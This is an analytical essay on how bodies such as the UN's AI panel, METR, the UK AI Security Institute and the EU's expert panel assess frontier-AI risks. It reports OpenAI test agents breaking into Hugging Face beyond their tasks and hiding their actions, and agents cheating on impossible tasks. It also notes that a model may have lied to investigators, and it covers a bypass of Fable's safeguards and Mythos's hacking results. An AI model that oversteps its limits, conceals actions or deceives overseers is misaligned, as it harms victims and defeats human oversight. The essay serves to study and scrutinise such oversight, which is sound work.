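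Tucker and colleagues also suspect a bias unrelated to money. They ask why the report concentrates on the most advanced models and catastrophic risks while giving less space to the everyday harms of existing systems, and observe that this focus matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. A lab could make the same complaint to serve its own interests. One reply is that governments need more help with catastrophic risks because they have less experience of them, but readers can't tell whether this was the panel's reason without a published account of how it chose its priorities.

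Bengio's two roles add to the difficulty. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report's summary of the research, and members of Mila, the institute Bengio founded, contributed to the panel's report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if two groups had reached the same conclusions independently, though using an existing review makes sense when time is short.

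In a broad survey, the panel can at least compare one company's claims with other research. That is harder in the short briefs it can issue between annual reports, and Oweke says these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The first brief dealt with a single incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

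## The UN panel's finding on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's computer systems without a person directing the individual steps. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.) The UN panel's brief on the incident, published on 21 September, was probably the first ruling by an international scientific body on a danger that particular AI models had shown. It came exactly two months after OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel had needed about a year and a half. The UN panel was faster partly because it collected no evidence of its own.

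### Where the evidence came from

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later (80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*). Hugging Face had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so the two accounts are a useful check on each other where they overlap. Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had reached, which was "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", according to Scientific American. But only OpenAI had the records that might explain why its agents had broken in.

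METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, was the only outside investigator whose work the panel cites in its summary. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is frank about the terms:

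- OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July.
- The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that the report indicated wherever this had affected something important.
- METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.
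- METR could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relations with AI companies, and that the fear of discouraging other labs from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. Admitting this makes METR easier to trust, but the problems are serious.

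METR agreed not to investigate how the behaviour had arisen during training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which are the subjects of the panel's most important conclusions. METR's work supports the panel's description of what the agents did in July, including that they recognised they were going beyond their assigned tasks and tried to conceal some of their actions. The panel had to rely on OpenAI's account and on research about other models to explain the causes. The brief covers events from May onwards, so the panel also relied on OpenAI for most of what happened before July.

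By Goldman's test, the agreement among the two companies, METR and the panel adds less than a minister counting four sources might think, because much of it comes from the same OpenAI records. When the United States gave the IAEA the Niger documents in 2003, the agency could compare them with genuine letters. The panel had nothing similar to check OpenAI's explanation against.

### What the panel concluded and what it left open

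The panel treated the events as established. It also found that greater capability can help a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intended, find loopholes and hide its actions. Stopping this incident therefore did not show that people would keep control of more capable agents.

The panel's explanation was more tentative. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". Its graver concern was that the way developers now train AI "can lead agents to adopt goals of their own", and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and cover up what they have done. For example, a model can learn during training to get high scores by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Because the panel wrote only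 that training "can" have this effect, its claim could be true of AI training in general even if something else had caused most of the trouble at OpenAI.

The press release was less careful in places. The panel said that the incident left open whether today's safeguards would work once agents could understand and plan around them, but in the next sentence it concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The same day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua put the stronger claim in its headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

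The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, and it warned against treating the lack of an estimate as reassurance. Declining was reasonable given the poor evidence, but it adds little to the panel's track record, because both a catastrophe and many years without one would be compatible with what the panel said. The claim about training is easier to test. The panel could have predicted, for instance, how often agents from other labs would break explicit instructions when researchers gave them impossible tasks.

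As in July, the panel made no recommendations. It reviewed methods used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, and left decision-makers to choose among them.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it for the General Assembly in New York. It promised to post later versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available, which should let readers see what has changed. The press release shows signs of haste, with the same sentence appearing twice in one member's quotation. The panel did not explain in the release which scientists had checked the brief, or whether all 40 members had signed off on it as they had on the July report. This omission matters more for a brief because briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Corrections may also come too late to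 matter much, since most of the leaders will already have read or heard about the first version.

### Whether the model or the company was at fault

Two of the researchers who had questioned the panel's independence soon objected to the brief too. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented a company's misconduct as a technical fault in its model. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical route because OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, left them without legitimate ways to reach it and failed to enforce its rules.

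They also object to language that gives agents human motives, such as the claim that the agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to help the group. They would have preferred the panel to emphasise corporate liability, which gives governments grounds to act without first settling the argument about catastrophe.

The brief's wording answers part of this criticism. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's explanation that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel counted the controls around the system among those choices. It acknowledged that neither alignment nor technical controls work perfectly, and therefore described several layers of protection. It also discussed civil liability, although it thought causation and very large losses would raise difficult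 questions. The panel did not excuse OpenAI, but the critics have a point about emphasis, because the panel wrote in its press release that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without naming who overlooked them.

METR's evidence partly supports each side. The developers of the test OpenAI was using estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. This supports the claim that OpenAI had left them no legitimate route, although nobody had intended it. But the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the permitted method, and the agents discussed this restriction extensively while working to get around it, so "It did exactly what it was built to do" is a strange description of what happened.

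The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI chose the training as well as the security. A court could hold the company fully responsible for an incident that misaligned agents carried out. The explanations differ mainly in what they imply for other labs. If poor security was the main problem, a more careful lab has little to worry about, but if the training was, every lab that trains its models similarly should expect similar behaviour.

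Two other labs disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, but their evidence has not settled this. Bengio said that the OpenAI case was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals", while Tucker and colleagues see a pattern of labs that test carelessly and then advertise the results as startling machine behaviour. An investigation of root causes, which METR has proposed, would provide better evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, independent researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is still much faster than most assessments governments rely on for other dangers.

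The choice of explanation could also have legal consequences. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. It warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. OpenAI's lawyers could quote the panel on training methods to argue that the whole industry has an unsolved problem, while their opponents could quote the sentence about basic cybersecurity. The panel would have no control over how lawyers used its finding, just as IARC had none over how they used its glyphosate ruling.

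OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that "misaligned strategies" had driven it. This change in explanation is not obviously self-serving. A critic might be suspicious because misalignment may sound less negligent than bad security, but a company that sells agents has little to gain from telling customers that its agents may ignore instructions.

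### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, two days after the panel published its brief, the UN Security Council discussed the risks of advanced AI. France called the meeting, which was the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

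Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license the most advanced AI. Although he had wanted in July to keep facts and preferences apart, he was now offering governments his preferences in the same week as the panel's facts, and news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair.

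Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed shared tests for loss of control and misuse, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records no objection from Altman to the panel's account of what OpenAI's agents had done.

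The panel's finding was easy for OpenAI to accept, though it looked unwelcome, because the company had already published many of the facts and much of the diagnosis. Its executives also risked little by endorsing international standards, since the standards did not exist yet and OpenAI's home government was unlikely to agree to them.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more critical of how people discussed the incident. He warned that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI in human terms could increase public fear, a complaint similar to that of Tucker and colleagues. His company was the victim, so he had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, but he did have an interest in limiting public fear because Hugging Face hosts openly available models that frightened governments might restrict. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents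 do. If such a rule had existed in July, the panel could have examined the evidence directly instead of relying on other people's accounts.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to AI development, disagreed about what should follow the panel's finding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Both positions concerned who should make rules for AI, and a government could hold either one while accepting all of the panel's findings. China also had little to lose by supporting governance here, because the company that had lost control of its agents was American. A brief about an incident at Alibaba would be a better test of China's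 support.

### Whether anyone acted on the brief

Many responses to the incident came before the brief. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that considers loss of control of AI the world's most pressing problem, lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, the two other labs' disclosures and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". In its August technical report, OpenAI had already promised to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely, work harder on alignment during training and centralise its response to incidents. The American authorities investigating OpenAI can demand documents and testimony, so they have little need for a summary of public evidence.

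No lab or government has clearly changed its conduct because of what the panel wrote. Some effects would be hard to see, such as an official in a small country taking the problem more seriously, and the brief was only about ten weeks old at the start of December. But it also gave the people most able to act very little new information. OpenAI, for example, had itself described the incident to the panel. By contrast, the Ozone Trends Panel told DuPont in 1988 that ozone losses the company had expected only in the distant future had already occurred.

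The change in state behaviour most likely to have resulted from the panel's brief is an agreement between the United States and China. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The agreement fits the panel's observation that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. But it came only five days after the brief, and governments usually prepare such agreements well before their leaders meet. The incident itself had also given both countries a reason to want one.

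The channel is consistent with what Kratsios had told the Security Council. The United States was willing to exchange information with its main rival but not to let international dialogue turn into global governance. A direct channel does not require either government to defer to anyone. Unless they agree on reporting rules, each can decide what counts as an incident and whether to mention one that embarrasses its own companies, and no third party will be in a position to fault it for staying silent.

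Other countries may learn nothing from these exchanges, even when an incident affects them. Australia is not a party to the channel. On the day the Council met, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

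## Company claims about dangerous AI and the outsiders who check them

When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking, no international body could test the claim. The UN panel had first met the month before, and it does not test models. A British government institute, a research organisation and security specialists checked the claim instead, and they disagreed partly because they measured different things. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models and never published its evidence. METR has since checked Anthropic's safety claims in more depth, on terms that Anthropic set or agreed to.

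### The claim about Mythos

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model was a leap forward in both skills. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

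Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Keeping a model off general sale costs money, which makes the claim that it is dangerous somewhat more believable, although the claim is also good publicity. The restriction also meant that most sceptics could not try Mythos for themselves.

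By May, some security specialists were calling the reaction overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits.

### What the tests found

Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to Mythos, and the institute ran two kinds of test. One was "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

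Such challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker who used more computing might get further. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial network.

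AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and left open whether it could succeed against well-defended ones. Few readers could mistake this for a claim that Mythos could break into a bank, but IARC's labels are easy to misread as claiming more than they do.

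AISI later tested a newer version, which completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that some people who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early version, while others used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

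Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests into a single index. Most of them measured exploit writing. In one, a model receives a description of a real flaw and succeeds only if it uses that flaw to run its own code on the target. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some of the scores came from the developers, and Anthropic made one of the tests that contributed most to the jump. But AISI's simulations also contributed to it, and Epoch concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits.

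Epoch could not show a similar advance in finding flaws, because no test of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of that rise may be due to spending, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

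Two smaller pieces of evidence support the sceptics. The startup AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE had given them the relevant code, though, which made the task much easier than searching an entire program. Mythos also searched curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and found one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already searched the code, and may have left few flaws for even a much better tool to find.

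Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Mythos's clearest practical advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

The UN panel's July report cited only Anthropic and its partner Mozilla in its passage on Mythos and, according to the critic at flyingpenguin, conveyed none of this disagreement. The critic is wrong to say that AISLE's results disprove a claim the panel repeated, that Mythos had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system which people had missed for 27 years. A small model's ability to recognise the flaw now doesn't mean anyone had found it before. But the results do suggest that restricting Mythos would protect people less than the panel's readers might assume. The panel could have addressed both points by citing AISLE and AISI.

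On 26 June, 15 days after Epoch published its review, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download meant the dispute no longer mattered.

### The Commerce Department's order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, while Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later, neither was available.

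Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told the administration about this on 11 June and that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not, and that evening the Commerce Department sent it an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

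The government did not publish the order or its reasons. The department probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had often used this power on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

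The evidence that later became public was weak. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. The researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask. Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison.

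The officials may have been worried about what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, rather than about the routine material Amazon's researchers had extracted. One official told Axios that other models were not a threat to national security because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. The researchers had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and the model behind them was one of the most capable hacking models in existence. Anthropic, which was arguing that its product added little risk, replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a bypass that worked across many kinds of attack.

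The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised officials early access to future models and computing power for their research. It also said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the centre did think that of the old safeguards, its assessment gave little support to the department's order. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That could mean the model had become safer or the company more cooperative.

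Anthropic complied without deferring to the government's judgment, disabling the models within hours while insisting that the government was wrong. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Tucker and colleagues similarly criticise the government for imposing and lifting the ban at its own discretion. The government also encouraged suspicion about its motives by not publishing its reasons. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

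No standard existed for how serious a bypass must be before a government should act, and even a fairer process would have needed one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies that sell AI models would be writing the test for when their own safeguards have failed.

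### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR warned in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found.

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and lets METR read fuller versions. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

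The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

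METR's agreement with Anthropic is temporary because it depends on the models being too weak to do catastrophic harm, and Anthropic is trying to make them stronger. Once they are capable of such harm, showing that they are safe will require evidence about safeguards and alignment, which METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this, but they have good reason to trust METR here. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but left the criticism intact, and neither organisation had an obvious motive to make Anthropic's monitoring look worse than it was. The review was still limited, because METR described it as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal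 report. METR was therefore checking the company's argument, not the models.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Some safety evidence could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see that evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

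METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research used such an arrangement. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

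Private evidence could change how a reader understood a public statement. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with all of this, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two.

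In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditors. Cotra argues that labs do not make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. METR therefore has to rely much more on judgment than an accountant who checks a company's books against accepted rules. Other researchers will find it hard to correct or improve that judgment if they cannot see what it was based on.

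### Access by permission

A lab that decides who may examine it can ask several reviewers and publish only a favorable review, which makes that review weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer would approve 80% of sound risk reports and 20% of unsound ones. If the lab asks only one reviewer, an approval makes the odds that the report is sound four times as high. If it privately asks three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one approval if it gets any, a sound report would pass 99% of the time and an unsound one 49% of the time. The published approval would then only double the odds.

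There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and its willingness to let METR publish criticism is some evidence that it hasn't. But outsiders can't rule it out unless they know about every review a lab has commissioned. Criticism that a lab allows to be published is more convincing than praise, because the lab had a reason to suppress it.

The reviewer also has to consider whether it will be invited back, as METR admitted it had when writing up the Hugging Face incident. METR's closer access to Anthropic began with a company announcement, and the company could withdraw it, whereas a state that shuts out IAEA inspectors breaks a treaty obligation. A foreign government also has reason for caution because it did not choose METR and cannot see the evidence that Anthropic removed. If METR called a Chinese lab's model dangerous on the basis of secret evidence, officials in Beijing would probably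 want more than METR's reputation before accepting the judgment.

Access to a company is also of limited use if its employees are afraid to talk. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the first report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, concerned an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they made public on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

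Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

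OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something that company policy forbids sharing. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

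The dismissals could make METR's work harder even if they were justified. An investigator with little time depends on employees to explain what matters and what is missing. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that were once normal at OpenAI. Employees who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong have good reason to answer METR's questions as briefly as possible.

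## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to issue alerts

METR can examine a lab's models only for as long as the lab allows it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a lab that refuses a formal request for evidence. The EU's 2024 AI Act also lets a panel of 60 outside experts warn the Commission about a model by issuing a "qualified alert". The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, but it has no obligation to do so. The panel has been working since the summer of 2026, but neither it nor the Commission has announced an alert.

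### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. Experts apply through an open call and serve renewable two-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer. If enough qualified people apply, the panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. On the European Commission's list of members, 49 of the 60 do. The other 11 include two Americans, one Chinese national and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel.

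The EU panel's rules on company ties are stricter than the UN panel's, which allow company employees to be members. Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. But because the rule is about experts' own jobs and contracts, it may not cover someone whose organisation tests models at a lab's invitation. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which does such testing. Organisations like Apollo and METR depend on labs' goodwill, but excluding everyone who works for them would deprive the panel of some of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models.

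The panel has limited independence from the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, formally appoints the chair and vice-chair they recommend, and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2* (2026). A lab could therefore argue that the panel is part of the regulator. The best reply is that members can start preparing an alert at any time without the Commission's permission.

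### From a concern to an order

Suppose the lab in the invented case has released its model in the EU, with safety filters, and a panel member reads the foreign institute's test results. The case could then go through these steps. The Commission or its AI Office may decline to act at any step except the first and third.

1. The member raises the concern, and the panel decides to prepare an alert.
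2. The panel wants the records of the lab's trial with volunteers. A "rapporteur", the member in charge of the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The Commission may decline to appoint a rapporteur, in which case nobody can make the request. The AI Office may also refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must respond within two weeks and give its reasons.
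3. The panel votes. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which means 31 of the 60. It must identify a contact at the lab, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers, and it may close the alert instead. If it wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. The Commission may order the lab to hand over documents and information. It may also decide not to, or talk to the lab informally first.
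6. The AI Office, after consulting the Board, may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can demand access to the model and even its source code. It may also decide that no test is necessary.
7. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may require the lab to reduce the risk. It may also require the lab to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may do none of these things, or accept promises from the lab and make them legally binding.
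8. If the lab disobeys, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. It may also choose not to.

An alert requires less proof than the steps that follow it. Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert is therefore a reasoned request for an investigation, not a finding that the model is dangerous. In the invented case, the institute's tests would probably justify an alert even if the panel found the lab's trial equally convincing.

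The panel can also issue an alert when a model meets the Act's criteria for "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model meets them if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can then designate the model as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. This kind of alert should be easier to agree on, because experts can estimate the computing used without deciding how much danger is acceptable.

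Most members would have to vote on the hypothetical alert without seeing all the evidence. Only the rapporteur and two other members can read the confidential documents that the Commission obtains from a lab. Even if all three supported the alert, at least 28 other members would also have to vote for it, relying partly on what those three told them. The restriction protects trade secrets and dangerous biological details, but it means a majority vote may reflect three people's judgment of the most important evidence.

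The two-week deadlines also leave the AI Office room to delay. It can ask for more information before it decides on an alert, and it does not have to treat the alert as complete until the panel has answered. The Act sets no deadline for testing the model or issuing an order once the AI Office decides to take action. The AI Office must explain why it has refused a request for information, but the implementing regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert.

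An alert is a weak legal trigger because it obliges the AI Office only to make a decision. Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" use its powers, and the Commission can also investigate without an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a law firm's copy of the relevant passage from the Act's preamble, suggests a stronger duty by describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble cannot create an obligation that the articles leave out.

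There is a good argument for this discretion, because scientists alone should not decide whether a model's benefits justify its risk. An alert still creates a record that the Commission was warned, so having done nothing would embarrass the Commission if someone later used the model to cause harm.

### The panel's first months

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Between those dates, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, none of them to the procedure for alerts.

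The amendments did give the AI Office more power over some AI products, including those whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can demand information, run tests, and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day a violation continues. But many of the rules it enforces for these products would be of little use in a dispute about pathogens, because they concern other matters, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine.

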